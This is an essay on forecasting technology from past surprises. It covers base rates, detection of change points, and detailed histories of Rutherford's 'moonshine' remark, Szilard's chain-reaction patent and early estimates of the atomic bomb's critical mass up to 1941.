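# Forecasting from past technological surprises, and recognising a turning point early

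## What counts as a technological surprise and as a turning point

Technological forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive, how fast it will improve and what it will change. Much of the argument in the field relies on precedent. People who expect a technology to arrive suddenly point to earlier ones that surprised the authorities of the time, especially the atomic bomb and the aeroplane, and conclude that today's sceptics may be just as wrong. Historians, psychologists, economists and statisticians have each studied part of the problem, but they use different terms.

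Someone who claims that a technology is about to change everything may add that the experts missed the last one too. How far that history supports the forecast depends on details the speaker usually leaves out: which experts they were, what they said at the time, and how often the same experts dismissed a technology that then came to nothing.

### Surprise to whom?

A technological surprise is a development that an explicitly stated group of people, shortly before it happened, either gave a low probability or expected much later. The American military has found the idea hard to define. Participants in a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009) found they had no standard definition, so they used four types supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency: a scientific breakthrough, the revelation of secret progress, faster progress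 than anyone had expected, and a new use of old equipment, such as the airliners of September 11. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, kept the four types and described surprise in general as "a mismatch between what is expected and what is experienced".

Each of those types of surprise depends on what someone expected. Secret progress cannot surprise the people making it, so the atomic bomb astonished the world in August 1945 but not the people who had built it at Los Alamos. People who know the science can still be surprised by how it is used. In the Second World War, the Germans tested chaff, metallic strips that blind radar, then ended the programme for fear that the British would learn of it. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against them.

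Sputnik shows how an event can surprise outsiders even when officials expect it. The Soviet Union shocked the American public and press when it put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, reviewed officials' earlier estimates. American intelligence agencies judged in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that a launch was possible before the end of the year. In June, according to the CIA, its scientific office reported that a launch was imminent. Moscow had also announced publicly in 1955 that it meant to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, which began in July 1957.

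Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's in-house journal, and the CIA's sixtieth-anniversary statement, *Sputnik* (2017), both conclude that there was no intelligence failure, and the agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the case rests on dated documents, which are much better evidence than recollections because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how likely an outcome looked once one knows that it happened. The documents also show the limits of what officials foresaw. Officials knew the the year of the launch but not the day, and President Eisenhower, who thought that a Soviet first in space would mean little, misjudged how the country would react. The public alarm was also less immediate than legend has it. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, the furor took several days to build while commentators worked out what the satellite meant.

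Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, concludes that few technological surprises are totally unexpected. If he is right, the claim that "nobody saw it coming" is nearly always false if taken literally.

### Jumps and turning points

A surprise is a development that people did not expect, whereas a discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, whether or not anyone expected it. The size of a discontinuity is how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and a new entry is 60 units above the trend, the discontinuity is 30 years.

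A technology can jump far ahead of its past trend without setting off further change. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern*, of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey of technological trends for the research group AI Impacts, estimates that this jump equalled around 400 years of progress. But the ship ran at a loss for years because the Far Eastern traffic Brunel had designed it for never materialised, and on many measures nobody built a bigger one for some forty years. The 400-year estimate is also uncertain. Grace had no full series for large ships, so she used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in and fitted a linear or exponential trend to their sizes. Those sizes seem to have followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

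A turning point is a lasting change in the rate or direction of a process, and it can happen without a large jump. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled vehicle, and began rising by 164 a year just after it. Yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series, because the new records followed one another so quickly. This result also depends on the choice of line, since splitting the series into several shorter trends gives jumps of 12 to 25 years.

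Grace noticed that jumps and changes in the rate of progress often happen together. A jump is therefore a good reason to check for a new rate, though the *Great Eastern* shows that a jump doesn't always come with one.

Some writers define a turning point more narrowly. The essay *Turning points* (2008), on the social-science blog Understanding Society, reserves the term for a contingent event, one that might not have happened, after which the old pattern is hard to restore. Any definition should include the difficulty of going back, since a change that reverses itself within a year is a blip. Contingency seems unnecessary, because people who have to plan around a speed-up will not much care whether it was inevitable.

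### The cases that nobody lists

A forecaster judges a new claim by comparing it with a set of past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. The choice of reference class can determine the base rate in advance. For example, if the class includes only technologies that experts dismissed and that then succeeded, the success rate is 100% by construction. The rate is lower among all technologies that experts dismissed, but calculating it requires a list of the failures, which few people remember.

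Ecologists have run into the same problem when looking for statistical warning signs that a lake or coral reef is about to collapse, because they often study the records of systems that did collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance, with no approaching transition to detect. Common warning statistics still gave warnings at an elevated rate. Selecting the systems that had tipped was enough to produce these apparent warnings. An anthology of famous technological surprises has the same flaw, because its compilers started from the technologies that succeeded.

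### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how a base rate and a piece of evidence combine. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of the moments that somebody might nominate as turning points really are turning points. That 2% is the prior, the probability before the evidence comes in. Suppose too that a certain sign, perhaps a burst of broken records, appears in 80% of the true cases and in 10% of the others. The posterior, the probability once the sign has appeared, is then

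(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) ≈ 14%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate moments, 20 are real turning points, and 16 of those show the sign. So do 98 of the other 980. An observer who announces a turning point whenever the sign appears will make 114 announcements and be right 16 times. The 98 wrong announcements are false alarms, and the four real turning points that did not show the sign are misses.

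The false-alarm rate of 10% is the share of ordinary moments that set off the alarm. It differs from the share of alarms that turn out false, which is 86%. A sign can distinguish turning points fairly well and still be wrong most of the time it appears, because ordinary moments are so much more common than turning points.

Now let the false-alarm rate fall to 1%, with everything else as before. The 98 false alarms shrink to about 10, and the posterior rises to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.0098), or 62%. Other changes to the invented numbers do less:

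| Prior | Sign appears in true cases | Sign appears in other cases | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |

A sign that never missed a turning point would barely help, at 17%. A useful sign is one that rarely appears unless a turning point follows. Yet most people who discuss turning points argue at length that a sign appeared before the last great change, and seldom check how often it appeared when no change followed.

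The same arithmetic applies to expert opinion. The objection that experts "missed the last one" counts one miss and leaves out how they judged all the other candidates. Experts who dismissed everything would miss every turning point, but their dismissal of the present candidate would carry no information either way, so a listener who had been relying on it should return to the prior of 2%. Past misses can therefore be a reason to disregard the experts' dismissal, but they are not evidence that the candidate is a turning point. Dismissal would count in a technology's favour only if experts dismissed real turning points more often than duds, and anyone who believes that needs evidence for it.

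### The price of waiting

An observer can cut a false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% by finding a better sign, if there is one, or otherwise by waiting for more data. Waiting lengthens the detection lag, which is the time between a turning point and its recognition by a stated observer.

The delay in recognising a turning point can be long even when able people are watching closely. Growth in American labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, picked up in the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) gathers the estimates that forecasters published at the time. The Congressional Budget Office put the long-run rate at 1.3% a year in early 1995, 1.2% in early 1997 and 1.8% in early 1999, then raised it to 2.3% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2001. Forecasters had also been slow to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. The White House's Council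 of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate in steps from 2.8% in 1970 to 1.5% in 1979, and economists in general needed about five years to grasp the slowdown's full size. McCririck and Rees (2016), using a business-cycle model, likewise found that the decline was hard to detect while it was happening.

The shift was hard to detect because productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the underlying rate changed, so one good year looks much like the start of a better era. Statisticians also revise the figures later. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule tracks what the forecasters did: each year, move the old estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the latest figure. Their main value for the fraction is 11.5%. A forecaster using it would need nearly six years to get halfway to a new underlying rate, even with the noise averaged out. At 22%, the highest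 value they considered, getting halfway takes about three years, but the forecaster also reacts about twice as strongly to a year that was good only by chance.

Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. The review *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces it to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives a small example of the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. A stream of random numbers averages zero until the 500th number, when the average rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see amid the scatter. A standard method keeps a running score that rises when a number fits the changed process better than the old one and falls when it fits worse, but never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a set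 threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 numbers after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it had already produced a false alarm at number 112.

Sixty observations cover one second of a signal sampled sixty times a second, two months of daily readings, or sixty years of a technology measured once a year.

No method removes the trade-off between raising few false alarms and detecting a change quickly. Xie and colleagues set out a proven minimum for the delay when false alarms must be rare. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so going from one false alarm in a hundred observations to one in ten thousand only roughly doubles it. Halving the size of a shift in the average, with the same noise around it, makes the delay about four times as long.

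An alarm that comes too late to act on is effectively a miss, even if it is accurate. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) finds the same tradeoff when the end date is fixed, with the shortest possible delay growing as the observer tolerates a smaller chance of a false alarm. With given data, then, an observer can reduce false alarms only by accepting more delay or more misses, and can get earlier warnings only by accepting fairly frequent false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Sometimes no choice works well. The ecological study *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that reliable warning can be hard to get from summary statistics even in a best case.

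The first three cases are histories of atomic energy before fission, of the atomic bomb and of powered flight. In each, letters, patents and public statements establish who expected what and when. The later cases cover experiments on hindsight; scored records of analogies, technological jumps, recession calls and announced breakthroughs; and two disputes about whether the present is a turning point. One of these disputes is about artificial intelligence since 2022.

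## Atomic energy before fission: Rutherford and Szilard, 1933–1938

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two large pieces. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first clear evidence of it in December 1938. People who argue from past surprises often tell two stories about the years before. In one, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". In the other, the refugee Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper and worked out the principle of the atomic bomb while crossing a road. Both stories have some basis, but the documents show that they exaggerate Rutherford's foolishness and Szilard's foresight.

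### Early expectations

Physicists knew that atoms held a great deal of energy long before anyone could extract it. In 1903 Rutherford, then in Montreal, and the English chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories of heat a year. That is enough to bring a small glass of cold water to the boil, and radium goes on giving off heat for centuries. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, notes that the two men supposed that all atoms contained this "atomic energy", and thought it might explain what keeps the sun shining.

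H. G. Wells took up Soddy's ideas in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). Szilard (1968) recalled the plot in *Reminiscences*: scientists learn to make matter radioactive in 1933, industry comes to run on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956.

Rutherford discussed the novel with a reporter in August 1914, while visiting New Zealand, where he had grown up. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity*, he thought Wells's suggestion "a dream of the future", because nobody had yet found a way to change the rate at which radioactive substances release energy. Even extreme heat and cold had no apparent effect. But he did not doubt that the energy existed. He said a pound of the gas that radium produces would deliver about 10,000 horsepower and melt any container. With enough of it, he said, one might even build something like the heat ray in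 Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By 1933 experimenters could transform atoms deliberately, though very inefficiently. In 1919 Rutherford had reported knocking hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen with alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive elements emit. Kragh records that Patrick Blackett, a younger colleague, later photographed about 420,000 alpha-particle tracks and found only eight transformations. Alpha particles and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and most of the particles lose their energy stripping electrons from atoms without entering a nucleus.

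In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split atoms with accelerated protons. Some newspapers exaggerated the implications. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes *Reynolds's*, which announced "limitless energy" and suggested that mankind's electricity supply might grow 160-fold.

Rutherford addressed hopes for atomic power on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the report in the *Times*. Rutherford said that a single transformation might release much more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way", and that anyone who looked to atoms for power "was talking moonshine". He was right about the average.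 For example, if each hit returned 160 times the proton's energy, but only one proton in a million (an invented figure) hit anything, the experimenter would get back about one six-thousandth of the energy put in.

Press accounts soon left out this reasoning. Today in Science History, a website of quotations, lists a *New York Herald Tribune* headline from the next day, "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, but did not mention proton beams.

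A contributor to Europhysics News (2011) defends the remark as true of a single reaction, but notes that a chain reaction is different. That defence works for the version in the *Times*, but not for a broader statement that Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve printed in 1939. There Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." His evidence covered only the methods known at the time.

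In a passage reproduced in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release nuclear energy, and that he played the prospect down as a deliberate policy, to delay a devastating new weapon for as long as possible. Rutherford may well have had that motive, since Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared someone might release the energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

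But Rutherford could have had that fear and still thought the danger remote. The speech doesn't settle whether he was concealing his view, because he would have said the same about proton beams if he had nothing to hide. In 1914 he talked readily to a newspaper about atomic bombs and heat rays, which is slight evidence against a policy of silence, though he may have grown more cautious later. Jenkin's suggestion is possible but unproven. Proving it would take private evidence that Rutherford expected what he publicly denied, and a general fear of misuse is much weaker evidence than that.

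### How a chain reaction works

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He recalled thinking about it as he walked, and having the idea of a chain reaction as he crossed Southampton Row. He recorded this account on tape around 1960, long after the bomb, so he may have remembered the events as neater than they were.

A letter Szilard wrote on 17 March 1934 supports part of this account. With it he sent some pages of Wells's novel to Sir Hugo Hirst, who ran Britain's General Electric Company (1934). "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but writers might forecast better than scientists. He said physicists had conclusive arguments against any new source of industrial energy at present, but he was not sure that they didn't "miss the point". Within about six months of Rutherford's speech, Szilard was contrasting Rutherford's word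 "moonshine" with Wells's forecast.

The physicists may have been overlooking the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and it does not lose energy by stripping electrons from atoms. In a chain reaction, a neutron enters a nucleus, which changes, releases energy and emits one or more neutrons. Those neutrons enter other nuclei, and the process repeats. Rutherford's objection no longer applies, because each reaction supplies the projectile for the next and the experimenter does not have to supply the energy for a million misses.

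Whether the process keeps going depends on k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction sets off. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) reactions, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is 1, each reaction leads to one more on average, and the chain is linear, continuing at a steady rate. If k is above 1, the chain is exponential. When k is 2, the number of reactions doubles every round, and after 80 doublings it reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

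In a linear chain, each reaction produces only one neutron, so k falls below 1 if any neutron escapes or is absorbed by the wrong nucleus. If each reaction produces two, the chain can lose some neutrons and still continue.

Size also matters, because neutrons escape through the surface and a big lump has less surface for its volume than a small one. With suitable material, there is a critical size above which k exceeds 1. Szilard's undated draft specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, treats neutrons as spreading through the material like a gas and multiplying as they go. The length scale in his equation is a√(f/3), where a is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions and f is the number of collisions needed to make one new neutron. If a were 3 centimetres and f were 300, for instance, the scale would be 30 centimetres. Szilard wrote that material just below the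 critical thickness could multiply the neutrons from a weak source a thousand times or more, and that above this thickness one could produce an explosion.

### What Szilard patented

Szilard had the theory of a chain reaction but did not know of a reaction that could sustain one. He filed his first British application on 12 March 1934, added others that summer and completed the specification in April 1935. He then assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until September 1949.

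Szilard's main example in the patent is a cycle of two reactions. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a double neutron, becomes carbon-13 and releases a single neutron. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs the single neutron, becomes beryllium-8 and releases another double neutron, which goes on to the next carbon nucleus. On modern figures, each cycle would yield about 3.3 million electronvolts. That is about 330,000 times the energy from burning a molecule of TNT, but only about a sixtieth of what a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. The chain is also linear, with each cycle starting at most one more, so k could never rise above 1. The double neutron, which nobody had observed, does not hold together. Szilard also added a quadruple neutron, and in the final specification he wrongly insisted that a chain needed two kinds of neutron.

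Szilard also proposed that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two, which would make the chain reaction grow exponentially. By modern figures, each such reaction would take about 1.7 million electronvolts from the neutron that triggers it. Szilard could not have learned this from the tables of 1934, and his reasoning from them was sound. He explained that the published mass of helium was wrong, which made beryllium appear unstable, and that the physicist Hans Bethe later found the error.

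Szilard came closest to the truth in his patent application of March 1934, where he wrote that chains of ordinary neutrons were possible in a "metastable" element, one whose nucleus is heavy enough to release energy when it breaks up. He named uranium and thorium as examples. The granted patent does not contain this passage. The passage is less prophetic than it looks, because he chose those two elements for their emission of alpha particles, which does not show that a neutron will split a nucleus or knock more neutrons out of it.

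Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has examined the patent with these errors left in. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), he says that Szilard in effect patented a conditional statement: if some nuclear process takes in one neutron and releases more than one, a chain reaction could release a lot of energy. Szilard knew of no such process, and no experiment supported his guesses. Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor.

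A defender of Szilard has told Wellerstein that this underrates the patent. He argued that inventors draft patents broadly on purpose, so what looks like confusion may be good legal practice. Examiners may also have cut the passage on uranium. The patent contains a sentence about producing an explosion above the critical thickness, which describes a bomb. Besides, the physicists who turned Szilard away had never read his specification and didn't believe in atomic energy.

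Wellerstein replied that his critic was picking out whichever of Szilard's ideas later proved right and excusing the rest. He argued that Szilard named uranium for the wrong reason and could not have known whether his reactions would run fast enough to explode.

Szilard did have an explosion in mind, as the defender claims, and he wrote it down in the draft specification. But Wellerstein has the stronger argument about what anyone else had reason to believe, because a correct theory of how neutrons would multiply gave no grounds for thinking that a suitable element existed.

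### Who turned him down

Szilard recalled that the physicists G. P. Thomson and Blackett showed no enthusiasm when he told them his idea. Blackett said he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but might in Russia. Szilard then asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all ninety-two elements. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Even in Szilard's own account, though, not everyone rejected the idea. The chemist Michael Polanyi, whom Weizmann had consulted, thought somebody ought to do the experiment.

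The General Electric Company turned Szilard down in July 1934, saying his invention was neither new nor of practical value. He had deliberately discussed only a way of making artificial substitutes for radium for medical use, so the refusal was not a judgement on atomic energy. The firm's scientists thought the method hopelessly inefficient, and Szilard told them they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. In October the firm apologised for crediting one of Enrico Fermi's discoveries to someone else, but still rejected Szilard's proposal.

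The patent examiner saw the material on critical size. The draughtsman W. J. Bowstead (1935) forwarded the examiner's queries to Szilard's side that April. The examiner complained that the discussion of critical thickness was "not sufficiently clear" and asked how large numbers of neutrons could come out of the surface if their density fell to zero there. He also asked what a neutrino was and whether Szilard had used the wrong symbol for thallium.

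Meanwhile, experimenters had been splitting uranium without realising it. Fermi bombarded it with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and thought he had made elements heavier than uranium. That September the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that he had not ruled out the possibility that the nucleus had broken into several large pieces. She was right, more than four years before fission was discovered, but she offered no supporting experiment and did not look for the pieces herself. Her suggestion also did not match anything physicists had seen. As Wellerstein put it to Grace, they expected a nucleus to gain or lose "a proton here or a neutron there", not to rupture completely. Szilard's defender thinks Szilard made the same mistake as everyone else by trusting that Fermi and Hahn's group had understood uranium and not investigating it himself.

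### Was it a mistake to dismiss him?

Szilard's colleagues had good reason to doubt that his scheme would work. It needed a reaction that nobody had observed, and every mechanism he proposed for it was wrong. Even in early 1939, after fission had been discovered, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at only about ten per cent, so a far lower estimate in 1935 would have been reasonable.

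Refusing Szilard the £2,000 is harder to defend. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the search would have been worth paying for if a new source of energy was worth more than £2 million. It is uncertain whether the search would have found anything. Wellerstein does not rate Szilard highly as an experimentalist, and Fermi had irradiated uranium without noticing fission. But Szilard would have been looking for extra neutrons, which Fermi was not, and a search through all ninety-two elements would eventually have reached uranium. Szilard was also a capable enough physicist by then. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers had shown that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium, which helped him win a fellowship at Oxford.

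However, the argument for funding Szilard in 1935 would have applied equally to any other scheme with a small chance of an enormous benefit, and without a list of the failures we can't tell how much it would have cost to fund them all. Given what they knew, Szilard's colleagues were right not to believe him, and it is not clear that they were wrong to keep their money. The real error was Rutherford's "not likely ever", because he ruled out methods he knew nothing about.

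Szilard eventually came round to the sceptics' view. In 1938 he tested indium, one of his last hopes, and found that its odd behaviour had an ordinary explanation. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann had found their evidence for fission that month. Szilard heard the news from his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton in January, and on the 26th he sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his letter. After five years of thinking about chain reactions, he knew to check next whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits.

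## From fission to the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In January 1939 nobody had yet observed neutrons from uranium fission, but physicists had good reason to expect them. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two fragments of a uranium nucleus together have about a dozen more neutrons than stable nuclei of the same elements. Szilard recalled seeing at once that the fragments must emit some of these neutrons. But the fragments could also lose the surplus slowly, as neutrons inside them turned into protons, and then too few might be released to sustain a chain reaction.

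Once physicists knew about fission, it was easy to think of a chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it independently within about a week. The US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* quotes a letter Szilard wrote immediately after hearing of fission, saying it might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs".

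### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard wanted to keep any discovery that fission released neutrons secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Fermi, who had just arrived there from Italy. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

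This account, too, comes from Szilard's tapes. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling from If Anyone Builds It, adds that Fermi reconsidered, but Szilard recalled that the disagreement lasted throughout their work together. Fermi thought the conservative approach was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions.

Fermi's estimate of a 10% chance of a chain reaction was defensible. A chain reaction required that fission release neutrons, that it release more than one on average, and that few enough of them be lost to other nuclei. Someone who gave those conditions chances of 60%, 40% and 40% (invented figures) would arrive at about 10%. The argument from surplus neutrons suggests a somewhat higher number, but one outcome can't show that Fermi was wrong, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The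 result favours a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by a factor of five, which is weak evidence from a single case. Szilard gave no number and wrote "perhaps" in his letter.

Fermi also seems to have considered the danger. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers, cites an account that Fermi calculated how big a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. On 4 February he wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand fission, and on 24 February a press release quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present.

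Fermi's mistake was to call a one-in-ten chance of a new kind of bomb "remote." The word implies that no one needs to act, and those odds did not justify inaction on the eve of a world war. Rabi accepted Fermi's number and objected only to the conclusion Fermi seemed to draw from it.

With a ten per cent chance of success, it was sensible to run a cheap test. Szilard asked his wealthy friends for money, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. An inventor with some royalties then lent him $2,000, which he used to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons in a single afternoon.

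### Good news for reactors, less for bombs

The next question was how many neutrons each fission released. According to Weart, the Columbia physicists estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Joliot's team in Paris published an estimate of three to four on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, between the two estimates.

These measurements should have raised a well-informed person's estimate of the probability of a chain reaction from around ten per cent to better than even, but their estimate for a bomb by much less. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in early 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of the total. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. To get a chain reaction in natural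 uranium, an experimenter has to add a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons down so that they are more likely to split uranium-235.

Fermi and Szilard tried water and thought for a while that it would work. Then George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that water absorbs too many neutrons. In July Szilard turned to graphite. He needed about $35,000 for graphite and uranium, but Columbia, the Army and the Navy would not pay. That summer he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter led to a government committee in October and a little money.

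Bohr doubted that anyone could make a bomb. Ord quotes him as saying in 1939 that it would mean turning the United States "into one huge factory". Joliot's team expected no bomb for many years, if ever, and Weart judges them entirely right about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Joliot's associate Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons that May. (Ord describes Perrin's material as uranium-235, but Weart says that nobody had yet seriously considered separating a substantial quantity of it.) A sceptic in the summer of 1939 therefore had a sound argument against one design, but anyone who treated it as an argument against every design repeated Rutherford's mistake.

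### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany at the University of Birmingham, had set out to correct Perrin's calculation. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he took his manuscript in February 1940 to Otto Frisch, another refugee, who had helped to explain fission a year earlier. A few days later, Frisch asked what would happen if they considered only uranium-235.

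In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated for the British government how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They assumed that nearly every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus causes a fission, that a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres before it hits a nucleus, and that each fission releases 2.3 new neutrons. From these figures they calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times the distance travelled, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere weighing about 600 grams. They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

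They also explained why a bomb cannot rely on slow neutrons. When a moderator slows the neutrons, their number takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7. The uranium heats up, bursts its container and spreads out in about that time, so the reaction stops after releasing little more energy than an ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235 the neutrons need no slowing, and the same growth takes four billionths of a second. The eighty doublings needed to split half a kilogram would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

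Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the true value for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times their estimate. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, and their guess greatly overestimated the chance of fission. The true radius is about 8.3 centimetres, only four times theirs, but mass depends on the cube of the radius.

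Still, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis fundamentally sound, which seems fair. Frisch and Peierls warned that the critical size was the one uncertain point, but they trusted their own estimate too much, saying they were "fairly confident" that it was about a pound.

Their estimate of the explosion was less accurate than it looks. They calculated a yield equivalent to about 10,000 tons of TNT, and *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) notes that this is within roughly a factor of two of the yields of both bombs dropped on Japan. But their figure was for a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, which would not have exploded at all, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium.

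The Frisch–Peierls memorandum should have changed even a sceptical reader's mind about the bomb. If he had multiplied its estimate of the critical mass by a hundred to be safe, he would have got 60 kilograms, which an aircraft can carry easily. The error in the estimate mattered more for the remaining problem, separating the isotopes. Frisch and Peierls thought about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, separating enough for a one-kilogram bomb would take ten days, and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months.

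### Commitment before proof

The British government responded by setting up the MAUD Committee in mid-1940. *The atomic bomb* (2026) records that the committee's chairman, G. P. Thomson, had shown no enthusiasm when Szilard described a chain reaction to him a few years earlier. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practicable. Later estimates of the uranium needed varied widely but no longer ran to tons. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes one of the estimates in the table, which was made for the German army.

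| Date | Who made the estimate | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee (for a complete bomb) | 10 kg |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2–100 kg |
| Spring 1942 | Anonymous report to German Army Ordnance | 10–100 kg |
| March 1943 | Physicists at Los Alamos | about 60 kg |
| True value | | 46 kg |

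The American committee's range of 2 to 100 kilograms was wide, but it contained the right answer and was narrow enough to act on. Wartime experiments at Los Alamos later narrowed it considerably. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) derives a figure of 50.8 ± 2.5 kilograms from those experiments.

The MAUD Committee did much worse on cost. Ord reports that it estimated $20 million for a plant making ten bombs a year, while the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than forty times as much. A government that relied on the committee's figure would have run out of money almost at once. Taken literally, Bohr's "huge factory" was even further off, and a government that believed it would never have started. At its peak, the American project used about 0.4% of the country's output and employed one worker in five hundred.

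Lyman Briggs, who headed the uranium committee in Washington, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had answered it, and alerted the American physicist Ernest Lawrence. Byers (2002) says in *Fermi and Szilard* that Fermi did not believe until about this time that a bomb could be built. Her evidence is that Oliphant had visited him in the spring of 1941 and found him uninterested in bombs and absorbed in his reactor. This is better evidence of what Fermi was working on than of what he thought possible.

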